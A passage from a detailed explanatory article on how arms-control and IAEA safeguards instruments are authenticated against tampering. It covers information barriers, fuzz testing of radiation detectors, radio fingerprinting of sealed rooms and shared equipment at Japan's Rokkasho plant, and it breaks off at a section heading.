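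Before each test, the monitor had to deliver two identical sets of its main measuring equipment in sealed containers. For most of this equipment, the host chose which set the monitor would use and added its own seals without opening the containers. The host could open the other set and inspect it for up to 30 days without the monitor's staff present. The monitor's staff could check their seals on the chosen set and travel with it to the test site. As long as those seals held, the host had no unsupervised access to the equipment inside.

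The procedure was different for the cables that went down the hole. While the monitor's staff watched, the host's staff unsealed both sets, mixed the cables, and randomly sorted them into two new sets before choosing one. If the monitor had prepared several cables in one set to work together, mixing would probably have separated them.

With only two sets, a monitor that had rigged one would have had a 50% chance of getting it into use, which is poor protection compared with ten copies. But in the third examination, after the test, the host could inspect the equipment the monitor had used, again alone and for 30 days. A monitor that had escaped detection at the airport could therefore still be caught a few weeks later. MacArthur's procedure has no equivalent, because a monitor can't take home an instrument that has measured a secret object.

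For some other equipment, including everything at the seismic stations that the monitor could use for the second method, the monitor was allowed to send just one set. The host could inspect that set alone for 30 days before anyone used it. This saved the monitor the cost of a duplicate, but under Brotz's rule the instruments then counted as host-supplied. Equipment that the monitor left in the host's country after a test and used again also counted as host-supplied, since the host could have inspected it alone in the meantime, so a cautious monitor would have bought new sets.

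The host gave up more control at the seismic stations, which were far from the bomb. The monitor could install tamper-detection equipment and put its own locks and seals on the rooms. After watching the installation and calibration, the host's staff could enter only by invitation. They received a copy of all the data before the monitor's team left.

These arrangements placed a heavy burden on both sides. The host had to announce its larger tests at least 200 days ahead and accept up to 35 foreign specialists at the site for the simplest tests, or 45 for more complicated ones. But because both governments could see the yield data, the monitor could take the recordings home and analyse them for as long as it liked, an advantage that warhead inspections lack.

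### Measuring plutonium behind a barrier

When the data are secret, the monitor sees only what passes through the information barrier. The US and Russian projects restricted this to "attributes", yes-or-no answers the instrument produces by comparing each measurement with an agreed threshold. A green light might mean a container holds more than 500 grams of plutonium, without revealing how much more.

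The United States built a first prototype for talks with Russia and the IAEA and demonstrated it in 1999, but nobody had certified or authenticated it. In August 2000, Russian officials visited Los Alamos to watch the next system measure a pit, the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration (FMTTD)* (2001) explains that the United States wanted assurance that the plutonium going into the Mayak store came from dismantled weapons, while Russia considered the mass and isotopic composition of its plutonium secret.

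The system checked six attributes in about an hour. It tested for the presence of plutonium, a mass above 500 grams, and a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, which is typical of weapons material. It also tested whether the plutonium dated from before 1997, was free of oxide, and was symmetrical to within 15%.

The US team began in open mode with two unclassified samples, an uneven stack of plutonium plates and 1.5 kilograms of plutonium oxide, to show that the system worked correctly. They then switched to secure mode and measured the pit. Still in secure mode, they remeasured one of the samples, which the Russians chose, to show that the lights showed the same results as before. The team also demonstrated that any attempt to breach the barrier made the system cut its own power, erasing the data in its memory.

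The demonstration succeeded on certification. US security officials had approved the system for use on a real weapon component, and the visitors learned only the agreed answers. The demonstration made less progress on authentication. White noted that the team documented the system as if Russia were going to authenticate it. Once the equipment was off, the visitors could look at it closely and question the experts, but they did not pick a copy at random and take it home.

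The two modes also made cheating possible. Switches detected whether the system contained a secret object, because that determined what it could display. A dishonest builder could have used the same signal to make the system measure correctly in open mode but turn on the green lights in secure mode regardless of the measurement.

The AVNG's design addressed this problem. The Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built the system in Sarov under a contract with Los Alamos (*Reference material manufacture and certification for the AVNG*) and demonstrated it to US observers in June 2009. It tested three attributes: the presence of plutonium, its mass and its isotopic ratio. *AVNG Authentication Features* (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, 2010) describes how the system divided the work between two computers. The control computer tracked the system's mode and controlled what was displayed. The measurement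 computer did the calculations and could not receive information from the control computer, so it had to treat a secret object in the same way as an unclassified one.

This blocks the obvious way to cheat, but others remain. The measurement computer still received the radiation data, so a rigged program might have recognised the test samples from their spectra. The control computer also determined which lights came on. A monitor would have to examine both computers to rule out a switch.

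During the AVNG demonstration, the US observers sat in a conference room with a telephone, while the machine stood in a separate secure area, inside a radio-shielded room according to *AVNG System Demonstration* (2010). The Russians ran the tests each morning for three days and filmed everything. In the afternoons, the Americans watched the video with Russian experts present.

To check that the video was genuine, the observers handed over an unpredictable object each morning, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's video. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. They also chose which plutonium sample to measure next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container in place of the one with radioactive sources. The video showed the expected results each time. This is good evidence that the Russians didn't film the tests in advance,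 but much weaker evidence about what was inside the machine.

The plutonium samples came from Russia too. The Mayak plant made them, and a Russian institute measured them and sealed them in containers. American scientists confirmed that the measurement data matched the certificates, and a seal was checked again during the demonstration. The monitor's confidence thus depended on a seal and on data it hadn't collected.

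Luke considered the joint measurements a first step in authentication but not an ideal solution, and said that how far authentication has to go was still an open question. He also thought the project had taken much too long. Experts met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, but many of them left before the system was finished, which caused further delays. Budgets and policymakers also caused some of the delay. AVNG's modular electronics might have suited random selection, but the demonstration randomized only the order of the measurements. The project showed that two rivals could design a machine together, but it left MacArthur's second question, "Is it working?", largely unanswered.

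### Dividing the instrument, or measuring less

Nearly a decade later, Benz and Tolk (2018) looked back on about 30 years of research in *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* and found it still difficult to give both sides the same assurance, especially when the equipment contains programmable parts. They proposed a modular system in which one side can supply the part that matters most to it and the other side can still trust that part.

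*Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a later Sandia design that divides a single processor in this way. The design separates the "red side", which handles secret data, from the "black side", which reports the result. The host supplies the red hardware, so it knows the hardware contains no hidden transmitter. The monitor supplies the program that runs on this hardware, so it knows how the instrument is supposed to calculate the result. The host and the monitor each have their own black side.

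This gives each party control over the part that worries it most. The monitor still has to make sure the host's hardware runs the program faithfully, and the host has to make sure the program doesn't hide extra information in the result. The program can hide less if the result is a single yes or no. Random selection could still help the monitor check the hardware by letting it take spare copies home.

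New START, the US–Russian treaty of 2010, avoided most of these difficulties with a simpler measurement. Its inspectors could use radiation detectors to confirm that an object the host had declared non-nuclear was not nuclear. If the declaration is true, the detector should register nothing above the natural background, which reveals no secrets about a warhead. The inspectors can therefore see the count directly, without an information barrier.

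The host might still want a detector that reads too low. Inspectors can check for a dead or insensitive detector by holding a small radioactive source next to it before and after the measurement, which is far easier than testing an instrument that requires kilograms of plutonium for the test. But a detector with a hidden switch could respond to the source and then ignore a warhead, so inspectors need to be able to trust the history of even this simple instrument.

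## Testing the instrument and its surroundings

A host can falsify a signed reading by altering the instrument or by staging the scene in front of it. Tests of the instrument reveal only alterations, because a properly working detector will count neutrons from a hidden source just as it counts those from a declared canister.

### Exact and functional comparison

Brotz divided inspections of treaty equipment into exact comparisons and functional comparisons. An exact comparison requires a copy that the monitor already trusts. For software, the inspector checks that every bit on the instrument matches that copy, or that both produce the same hash. A single different bit counts as a failure, so the result leaves very little doubt.

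A matching hash covers only what the inspector compared. In *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024) gave the example of an environment variable, a setting outside the program that can determine which library of supporting code the computer loads. If the host changes this setting to point to a doctored library, the unaltered program will load it, and the program's hash will still match. The inspector also has to read the memory independently, because a rigged instrument could return the clean copy's hash instead of calculating its own.

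When the parties first examine a new design, they have no trusted copy to compare it with. Even with approved source code, the machine code can vary with the compiler and its settings. In these cases the inspector has to make a functional comparison, working out what the item does and checking that against the agreed requirements or an earlier stage of the design. Machine code that passes can then serve as the trusted copy for an exact comparison at the next inspection.

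Functional comparison is harder because the inspector must confirm that the item does what the parties agreed and nothing else. An inspector can test every agreed function, since the requirements list them, but nobody has a list of the hidden ones. If a hidden switch responded to one particular 64-bit number, an inspector trying a million numbers a second would need more than half a million years to try them all. The inspector therefore also has to study how the device is built. Brotz noted that many of the tools for this were still a research topic or did not exist. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, expected processors to be the hardest parts to verify because they are likely to be the most complex.

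Brotz wanted researchers to judge these tools by their sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of genuine matches that the tool identifies as matches. To measure it, testers lay out a board from each of several unmodified circuit designs and compare each board with its design. Specificity is the share of real differences that the tool detects. To measure it, testers add or remove parts of a design, lay out a board from the modified version, and compare that board with the original design.

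Readers who know sensitivity and specificity from medicine may get them backwards, because a medical test is positive when it finds a disease, while Brotz's comparison is positive when it finds a match. If a tool passes 95 of 100 sound boards and rejects 80 of 100 modified ones, its sensitivity is 95% and its specificity is 80%. Inspectors using a tool with low sensitivity will suspect honest hosts, and those using one with low specificity will miss tampering.

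Brotz suggested that one organisation develop the equipment and another test it blind. This would keep the inspectors from knowing the answers in advance, but the measured specificity would still apply only to the kinds of modification somebody had thought to try, and a host will look for other kinds.

The parties also have to decide how much checking is enough. Kouzes and colleagues warned that costs rise disproportionately as the required confidence increases, and that confidence never reaches 100%. *Adapting the Common Criteria as a Standards-Based Approach for Authentication and Certification* (Benz, Tolk and MacDougall, 2017) explores a graded scale for treaty equipment, borrowed from an international standard for computer security. Each higher level requires a broader and more rigorous evaluation. Such a scale would at least let two governments negotiate over a level instead of arguing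 about every component.

### A detector with a 1970s processor

Functional comparison is easier when the device does less. Kouzes and colleagues advised designers to accept weaker performance if necessary, consider an older processor without unneeded features, and use a minimal operating system or none. Commercial detectors have instead become more complex. In *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification*, Polack, Brubaker and colleagues (2020) thought that a commercial detector with limited functions might have been acceptable for sensitive measurements twenty years earlier. By 2020, most commercial systems came with smartphone interfaces and wireless data transfer.

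In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) took the advice about older processors to an extreme. They built a prototype for inspecting warheads around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor, designed in the 1970s, has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions.

A chip this limited has little room for hidden functions. Kütt and Glaser also thought it implausible that a 1970s manufacturer had built in a weakness that could defeat a warhead inspection nobody had yet designed, and that no one had noticed it since. Other projects have photographed the chip, reconstructed its entire circuit and built a replica from individual transistors, so inspectors have an unusually good reference for checking their own chip.

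The prototype uses a sodium iodide crystal to detect gamma rays. The detector turns each ray into a voltage pulse whose height depends on the ray's energy. A custom card converts the height into a number, and the 6502 processor sorts the pulses into 256 channels. Pieces of thorium-containing welding rod around the crystal emit gamma rays of a known energy, which the program uses to calibrate the energy scale.

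After recording 262,144 pulses, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate, the program merges the channels into 12 broad bands. It compares these with a template, a spectrum recorded earlier from a trusted item. For each band it squares the difference between the two counts and divides by the template's count. The item passes if the sum of the 12 results is below an agreed limit.

Kütt and Glaser tested this with a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and the same source plus a weak caesium-137 source as the false one. They measured each 150 times, and the results clearly separated the two. They also measured another pair of sources with both the prototype and a modern detector, and the two detectors recorded essentially the same spectrum.

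The program takes about 4,000 bytes, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the space that White's Windows-based system needed, so a determined inspector can read its machine code one instruction at a time.

The age of the design is less reassuring if the host supplies the chip, because manufacturers still produce the 6502 and a host could put a new chip with extra circuits into an old-looking package. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate ways to confirm a component's age and the use of X-ray microscopy to compare chips with the known design. The prototype's high-voltage supply was a modern commercial module, though they thought ordinary separate parts could replace it. The test used small laboratory sources, so it showed that the old processor is fast enough but not that either side would accept the machine next to a warhead.

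Polack and colleagues kept the arrangement of the parts simple. Each module has one job, and data flow in one direction only, from the detector to the final display. The inspector can test each module by checking that a given input produces the right output. A processor near the end of the chain can't change how the detector electronics behave, which removes one way of building a hidden switch. If the two sides supply alternate modules, each side controls the inputs and outputs of the other's modules. The processor could still falsify the result it passes to the display, so somebody has to examine the processor as well.

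### Differential fuzz testing

After an instrument passes its examination, the monitor wants to know whether anyone has changed it since. Under New START, the host could partly dismantle the monitor's detector during an eight-hour examination with an inspector present, and the equipment stayed in a host-controlled facility between inspections. Inspectors checked the detector with a radioactive source but did little or nothing else to test the counter's software.

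Programmers have used fuzz testing since the late 1980s to find bugs by feeding random inputs to a program and seeing whether it crashes. In differential fuzz testing, they give the same random inputs to two versions of a program and look for different outputs. Vavrek and colleagues applied this method to a radiation detector, mostly by randomizing its settings, in work published in *Science & Global Security* in December 2025.

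The monitor first measures a radioactive source many times, with new random settings each time, and keeps the settings secret. The host then takes the instrument away to certify it. When the monitor gets it back, it repeats the measurements with the same settings and compares each new spectrum with the old one. With enough odd combinations of settings, the monitor may set off a hidden switch without knowing its trigger.

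Radioactive decay is random, so two spectra from an honest detector never match exactly. The team scored the difference between them with this formula:

score = (1/J) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′)

Here p and p′ are the old and new counts in one energy channel, and J is the number of channels (1,024). Random variation alone should give a score of about 1. A channel with 100 counts the first time and 110 the second adds 100/210, or about 0.5, to the sum. If the second count is 150, it adds 2,500/250, or 10.

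The researchers attacked their own detector by secretly replacing functions in a widely used software library. The measurement program itself stayed the same, so a hash of its source code would not have revealed the attack. In their first scenario, the host knows an inspection will take place between 2 and 3 pm on a Friday. The host removes 10% of the nuclear material from a weapon, and during that hour the altered library duplicates 10% of the detected gamma rays to make up the difference.

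In the second scenario, the software compares the total count with an expected figure (9,580 in the experiment) and drops or duplicates gamma rays to bring the total closer to it. Unusual detector settings also change the total, which makes the software apply corrections even when no weapon is present.

| Comparison | Alteration | Untampered instrument | Altered instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, before and after | Duplicates 10% of counts from 2 to 3 pm | No score above 2 in 100 tests | 38 of 100 scores above 2 |
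| One detector, before and after | Corrects the total count towards 9,580 | 1 of 100 scores above 4 | 70 of 100 scores above 4 |
| Two different detectors | Duplicates each count with 50% probability on Sundays | Most scores between about 3 and 15 | Affected scores visibly higher; no rates given |

About a third of the random clock settings fell in the attack hour, so we would expect roughly 38 alarms if every triggered measurement set one off. The 38 alarms therefore do not mean that the method detects this alteration only 38% of the time. A single alarm is enough to prompt an investigation.

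But the test favored the monitor, because the researchers picked clock settings between 1 and 4 pm, a range they knew contained the attack hour. If the trigger could be any hour of the year, 100 random settings would have about a 1% chance of hitting it. A real monitor could improve its odds by including the times of its own inspections among the settings, since those are the hours when the host needs the switch to work.

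The false alarm rate is harder to judge because two untampered series are far too few to establish one. Vavrek and colleagues counted a series as suspicious if any one of its scores crossed the threshold, and one of the two failed by that rule. The high score came from the first measurement, possibly because the detector had just started up, so discarding the first measurement might solve that problem. If each measurement had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a series of 100 would have a 63% chance of failing under the same rule.

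The researchers also doubled the threshold from 2 to 4 for the second scenario, probably because the detector's response had drifted more with the surroundings. They called their adjustments somewhat ad hoc. This kind of detector has temperature-sensitive electronics, and the team collected both series in the same place within a few hours. A detector that spends six months in another country would probably drift further.

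### Comparing one detector with another

The original method also limits the monitor to the settings it tried before handing over the instrument. If the monitor later learns of a new kind of attack, it can't record a new baseline. Detectors already in the field may have no baseline.

In *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, Li, Vavrek and Peisert (2026) therefore tried using a different detector as the reference, one that could have stayed in the monitor's laboratory the whole time. They had three sodium iodide detectors, two made by Harshaw (one of them in 1985 or earlier) and one by Bicron. Each blurred gamma-ray energies by a different amount.

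Li and colleagues first calibrated the detectors with europium-154, so that the same energy appeared in roughly the same place on each detector's scale. They then took 100 spectra of 30 seconds each from every detector, using the same random settings. In a second run, altered software duplicated about half the counts whenever the randomly chosen clock setting fell on a Sunday.

Two untampered detectors now differed so much that most of their scores were between about 3 and 15. The threshold of 2 that had worked for one detector would have wrongly flagged nearly every untampered pair. The altered scores were hard to pick out when plotted in the order of measurement, but became obvious when the researchers plotted them against pulse width, one of the randomised settings. The normal scores followed a curve, and the altered ones were well above it.

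The method worked across manufacturers and decades of ageing, whether the reference detector was more or less precise than the suspect one. The fixed threshold did not carry over, and each pair of detectors had its own curve. Li and colleagues separated the altered scores by eye and gave no detection or false alarm rates. Their alteration was much cruder than the 10% duplication in the earlier experiment, and they left smaller alterations for later work.

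Another difficulty with relying on the shape of the curve is that the altered software was dormant during most of the measurements that produced it. An alteration active at every setting would raise the whole curve, and a monitor might mistake this for an ordinary difference between two crystals. A source of known strength should reveal a permanent change of that size, so the monitor would need both tests.

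Both experiments used caesium-137. Vavrek and colleagues acknowledged that a better switch would analyse the spectrum and act only when it detected weapons-grade uranium or plutonium, so a caesium test would never trigger it. They compared this with the Volkswagen diesel scandal, in which the cars' software detected emissions tests. The monitor could instead fuzz the detector with uranium and plutonium sources, but these are much harder to transport and handle.

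Time also limits testing, since a series of 100 half-minute measurements takes 50 minutes and a million would take almost a year. In *ConTest*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) called the enormous range of possible physical and digital inputs an open research problem for fuzz testing in general. Berkeley Lab's *Using Fuzz Testing to Detect Software Tampering* describes a related but more selective approach, which uses information about which parts of a program have already run to guide the choice of new inputs.

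Fuzz testing is also least useful for the most secret measurements. Designers of warhead systems deliberately leave out adjustable settings, and an information barrier may release only one to six bits, which gives the monitor almost nothing to compare. The method seems better suited to unclassified instruments that spend long periods in the host's custody. Even there, damage or age could cause an anomaly, so an anomaly justifies opening the instrument but does not prove that the host tampered with it.

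### When the scene is false

In the Friday scenario, the host could get the same extra 10% without changing the software by hiding a radioactive source with a similar spectrum beside the weapon. The detector would be working properly, and the signing device would sign an accurate count that included radiation from the hidden source.

A host can also mislead some sensors without touching them or changing what they are supposed to measure. *PhyFuzz* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues) describes a system that automatically aims sound, laser light and electromagnetic signals at sensors to find ones that cause false readings. The system found 46 weaknesses in 13 sensors of nine types, including six not previously disclosed. A monitor could use such a system to choose between sensors before installing them.

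Inspectors can test both the detector and the space between it and the canister by placing a calibration source where the canister will stand. A source held against the detector shows that the detector responds, but would not reveal shielding a metre away. Kouzes and colleagues wanted inspectors to measure the properties of reference sources independently and choose among them at random. Inspectors also have to check the seals on any sources left at the site, because a host that swaps a source can make a faulty detector appear correct.

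Testing an instrument with a source that should fail is as useful as testing it with one that should pass. CONFIDANTE, an instrument developed at Sandia, compares two objects on opposite sides of a detector. A cylinder rotates around the detector, with a pattern of openings on one half and the inverse pattern on the other. If the objects are identical, their signals cancel and the count rate stays constant, so the monitor can watch the count live without learning the objects' shape.

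But a constant rate could also come from a detector that isn't responding to either object. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* reports that identical plutonium dioxide hemispheres gave a constant rate in one test, and that two different objects did not cancel out in another. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues later demonstrated both kinds of measurement as part of a procedure for building confidence in the result (*Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, 2025).

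Two identical dummies would cancel out just as well as two identical warheads. The comparison proves something about warheads only if both sides agree that one of the objects is genuine and the monitor has a reason to believe it, such as having picked that object from a deployed missile.

Using different kinds of sensors makes it harder for the host to stage a deception. Kouzes and colleagues pointed out that a host trying to get into a sealed enclosure in view of a camera needs two separate deceptions to work at the same time. If each had a 10% chance of escaping notice, both together would have a 1% chance, as long as success with one didn't make the other easier, as it could if both sensors lost power together.

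The sensors should also respond to different physical effects. Lead around a canister stops most gamma rays but lets many neutrons through, and a weighing platform would register the extra weight. But the host has to certify each additional instrument, and each one can produce false alarms.

**Unannounced visits** deprive the host of the schedule it needs for the Friday attack. The host would have to either keep the alteration active all the time, which makes it easier to find in an ordinary test, or find a way to switch it on when inspectors arrive. Visits can also expose a staged scene in front of an unattended sensor. If a host keeps a false scene in place for 30 days, four visits on random days of the year have about a 29% chance of catching it, and twelve visits have about a 64% chance.

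Surprise visits require the host to keep escorts ready at all times and risk exposing unrelated secrets. They are also hard to combine with certification, because the host needs time to examine the monitor's equipment. New START required the monitor to send its own equipment 30 days before an inspection for this purpose. A monitor can arrive unannounced only if certified equipment is already in the country, and then somebody has to protect that equipment between visits.

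### Radio challenges to a sealed room

An unpredictable challenge, like the baggage tags at the AVNG demonstration, makes an old recording useless. In *Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues (2023) automated this kind of test for a whole room, with stored nuclear warheads as the main application.

The experiment used a steel container, 6 metres long and just over 2 metres wide and high, that held empty steel drums, two antennas and 20 small aluminium mirrors on motors. One antenna transmits a radio signal, which bounces off the mirrors, walls and drums before reaching the other antenna. The signal strength received at 100 frequencies from 3 to 9 gigahertz is the container's fingerprint for that arrangement of mirrors. Each mirror has 200 positions, so there are about 10^46 possible arrangements.

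The monitor visits once to install the equipment. After sealing the room, it tries many random mirror arrangements, records the fingerprint each one produces, and keeps this list secret from the host. From then on, the monitor works remotely. It sends an arrangement from the list, the host's equipment turns the mirrors and returns a new fingerprint, and the monitor compares it with the recorded one. The monitor uses each arrangement only once. It can also send arrangements that aren't on its list, because the host can't tell which answers the monitor can check.

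The secret in this scheme is the monitor's list. The host has no secret key to steal, and the sensor doesn't need a tamper-resistant housing. Setting the mirrors and taking a measurement takes about 0.4 seconds, so the monitor could collect enough fingerprints for one check a minute for a year in about two and a half days.

Moving a drum about 1 millimetre changed the fingerprint by an amount that exceeded its average variation over four weeks by more than three standard deviations. Moving the drum 7.5 millimetres had about as much effect as removing it. Temperature and humidity varied over the four weeks, but repeated fingerprints of the same arrangement stayed much closer to each other than to fingerprints of other arrangements.

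A cheating host would need to produce the right fingerprints after changing the room. Measuring every arrangement of the mirrors in advance would take around 15 billion years. Tobisch and colleagues counted only eight distinct positions for each mirror, because small turns make little difference, but this still leaves about 10^18 arrangements. They also estimated that a full simulation of the radio waves would have to be a thousand times larger than the largest that supercomputers could run at the time.

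Machine learning is a more serious threat. The researchers trained a neural network to predict fingerprints from mirror positions. With about a million examples, it could not fool the monitor when 16 or more mirrors were moving. They estimated by extrapolation that it would succeed against 16 mirrors after about 3 million examples, which would take two weeks to collect, and against 20 mirrors after about 11 million, which would take eight weeks.

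A host that controls the room might well have eight weeks. It could collect examples by running the equipment between the monitor's queries, and even queries the monitor can't check would give it more. The estimate also dates from 2023. Tobisch and colleagues assumed that better networks would reduce the number of examples needed only by a constant factor, but a factor of ten would cut the eight weeks to less than one.

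Adding mirrors would help. Going from 16 to 20 mirrors increased the required examples nearly fourfold. If the same power law continued, 40 mirrors would require almost eight years of measurements, but that is a long extrapolation from a few weeks of data. A prudent monitor would use many more mirrors than it seemed to need and return periodically to record a new list.

The same principle can protect a much smaller space. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) describes a version inside a desktop computer case, where an electronically controlled surface replaces the mirrors. To simulate an attack, a robot pushes a thin needle into the case through small holes. This kind of protection might detect an intrusion anywhere inside an enclosure, including places that a wire mesh doesn't cover.

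The radio signal may be an obstacle to using the system around warheads. A safety concern kept radios out of Sandia's warhead seal, and a host would have to resolve it before letting the system run for months in a weapons bunker. The fingerprint also shows only that the room hasn't changed since the monitor's visit. Radio waves at these frequencies don't pass through a steel drum, so the monitor must establish what the drums contain by some other means before sealing the room.

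The contents of the room then have to stay in place. If a worker moves one drum for maintenance, every fingerprint on the list is out of date, and the monitor has to come back and start again. This is tolerable in a bunker that stays closed for months, but it would be a constant nuisance in a busy store like Mayak. Tobisch and colleagues also suggested using the method in data centres, where replacing a single server could have the same effect.

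## Equipment and data streams shared with the facility operator

Radio fingerprinting suits a room where nothing moves, but in a working nuclear plant material moves all day. The operator already tracks it with scales, pressure gauges and radiation detectors. The IAEA can install its own instruments beside these or share one set with the operator, known as joint-use equipment.

### Why the IAEA shares, and why it hesitates

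The IAEA has relied on operators' instruments since it began inspecting reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent reactor fuel to recover its plutonium and uranium. Its first such inspection was in 1969, at West Valley in New York. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) reports that the inspectors mostly watched the operator take measurements and noted the readings. One lesson from West Valley was that the agency needed more measurements of its own.

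Duplicating every instrument isn't practical. Tolk and Zendel pointed out that sharing equipment can reduce purchase and maintenance costs, as well as the radiation dose to inspectors and technicians. It may also make inspections less of a burden for operators. In some places, the operator's equipment provides data that the IAEA couldn't easily get any other way. The IAEA's standard agreement with states also requires the agency to make full use of the state's own accounting system and avoid unnecessary duplication.

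If the agency bases its conclusions on the operator's equipment, people may doubt that the conclusions are independent. An operator that knows exactly how an instrument performs and can see its data may also find it easier to evade, for instance by acting when it knows the instrument has failed. Tolk and Zendel thought this problem was especially serious with seals. Protecting a shared instrument against tampering can also cost more than sharing saves.

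### The terms of a joint-use arrangement

The IAEA's internal policy on sharing, Policy Paper 20, took effect on 26 April 2006. As Tolk and Zendel described it, the deputy director general for safeguards must approve each arrangement, and specialists must check for weaknesses in the system as it will be shared. Each instrument already goes through a review before the agency uses it anywhere, but sharing can give an operator data or access that the earlier review didn't consider.

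After authenticating the equipment, the IAEA puts it under its own seal or a common seal. The operator can't open it without an inspector present, even if the operator owns it. Tolk and colleagues added that only IAEA staff may maintain the parts that matter for security. This saves the operator the cost of maintaining them, but a failed part may have to wait for an inspector to arrive. The arrangement should therefore specify how the parties will handle calibration and routine maintenance.

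The operator also needs the IAEA's approval for any software change, and agency staff will probably install it. A large change may require a new search for weaknesses. The operator may have to wait for data from the instrument, and may never receive some of it.

These limits on access and data prompt the partners' complaint, "Why don't you trust us?" The IAEA answers that such trust would let them alter the evidence. That is a good reason to keep the seal on, but it doesn't help an operator whose production line has stopped because of a broken sensor. Ehinger and Johnson suggested keeping replaceable modules at the site and designing instruments that report enough about their own condition for technicians elsewhere to guide a repair. Tolk and colleagues wrote that the agency may be able to install some updates without a visit if the operator allows remote access. They also advised against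 sharing if delays in receiving data would cause the operator serious problems.

If equipment doesn't meet all the terms, the parties can agree on extra measures to make up for a particular shortcoming. The IAEA can also use readings from equipment it doesn't trust to check whether other information is consistent.

The IAEA does not appear to have published newer rules on joint use. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) still listed the deputy director general's approval and an independent vulnerability assessment among the requirements. Staff from the IAEA, the Japanese government and a Japanese operator wrote in *J-MOX Project* (Chew, Emmer and colleagues, around 2024) that shared equipment at a new plant had to meet the agency's joint-use requirements. They mentioned no change to those requirements.

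### Sharing at Rokkasho

The largest test of joint use has been the Rokkasho Reprocessing Plant in northern Japan, designed to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. The IAEA began planning for it in 1987. Ehinger and Johnson wrote that everyone involved had always known the available measurements were too imprecise to reliably detect the loss of a weapon's worth of plutonium from such a large plant. The IAEA therefore also wanted to monitor the process itself to check that the operator was running the plant as declared.

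By 2009 the plant had more than 50 measuring or monitoring systems and about 70 surveillance cameras. A group of more than 50 experts that met between 1988 and 1992 had preferred independent instruments, but accepted that limited money and space would sometimes make sharing equipment with the operator unavoidable.

Ehinger and Johnson described 19 systems. The IAEA shared 12 with the Japanese state's inspectors only, and five with both the state and the operator. Some examples show how different the arrangements were:

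| Equipment | Purpose | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Precise pressure gauges on 12 key tanks | Measure the volume and density of solutions | IAEA and state |
| Signals split from the operator's sensors on 80 other tanks | Follow solutions through the process | IAEA, state and operator |
| 142 neutron detectors around glove boxes | Estimate the plutonium inside | IAEA, state and operator |
| Automatic sampling system | Take samples from tanks for analysis | IAEA and state, using a modified system that the operator owns |
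| Scale and gamma detector for uranium bottles | Check weight and enrichment | IAEA only |

When the IAEA shared equipment with the state's inspectors, it also had to make sure that the state couldn't use its knowledge of the equipment to help the operator defeat it.

The sampling system shows how the agency can use a machine it doesn't own. Small vials travel through a network of pneumatic tubes at 20 metres a second, from a feeding machine to one of 23 sampling benches and then to a laboratory. The IAEA and the state installed their own detectors along the tubes. The detectors record when each of the inspectors' vials passes and how long the trip takes, so an unexplained delay could show that somebody had diverted a vial.

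Even independent gauges can depend on the operator's equipment. To measure the contents of a tank, the system blows air through a tube into the liquid. The deeper or denser the liquid, the more pressure the air needs to escape at the bottom. On the 12 most important tanks, the inspectors have their own gauges, accurate to 0.05% of the volume. But these gauges are connected to tubes built into the tanks, so a fault in a tube affects the readings however accurate the gauge is.

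While the operator was preparing the plant for use, one tank accidentally gave false pressure readings. The tank measures the dissolved fuel entering the process, and protective sheaths on its tubes had trapped air bubbles. The operator had to cut the sheaths away, which took a lot of time and money. A host could create a similar fault on purpose, so the IAEA also checks the airflow in the two most critical tanks.

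For the 80 less important tanks, the inspectors rely more on comparing readings. Their software calculates how much solution left one tank and how much arrived in the next. An operator that falsifies the first reading also has to falsify the second, and perhaps others further along. At a small German plant that closed in 1990, inspectors recorded data by hand from paper charts for 25 tanks. Ehinger and Johnson thought that faking several charts consistently would have taken the operator great effort. Consistent readings are less reassuring in a modern plant, where a computer could generate matching false readings for every tank. Inspectors therefore also need other checks, such as portable pressure gauges, cable testers and samples taken at short notice.

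Joint use of equipment at Rokkasho was expensive because most of the systems were designed with few or no authentication features, and adding them later raised the total cost significantly. The inspectors dropped a plan to share an operator's system for measuring waste drums because they couldn't justify the cost of authenticating it. Ehinger and Johnson recommended that the IAEA, the state and the operator each have their own measuring systems wherever possible. They thought it might have been cheaper for the IAEA to own the equipment from the start, although lack of space would always force the parties to share some of it.

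J-MOX, the next plant on the same site, will nevertheless share equipment extensively. It will make reactor fuel from Rokkasho's plutonium, and its safeguards will include more than 20 unattended measuring systems and more than 50 cameras. Chew and colleagues wrote that the IAEA, the state and the operator will each own and maintain some of the equipment, and argued that nobody could safeguard such a complex plant without pooling resources. The main change from Rokkasho is that a joint committee has worked on the equipment since 2006. The committee must approve requirements, designs and test results before the next stage of work begins.

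Despite early planning, the IAEA still had to work out around 2024 how to securely split the signals from one of the operator's systems, which will measure material left inside glove boxes, and how to authenticate the data. There is some time left because construction has run late. JAIF, Japan's nuclear industry association, gives fiscal 2027 as the target for completion. However, Chew and colleagues warned that equipment already delivered could age, and its software go out of date, before the plant starts.

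### Why readings wait for the declaration

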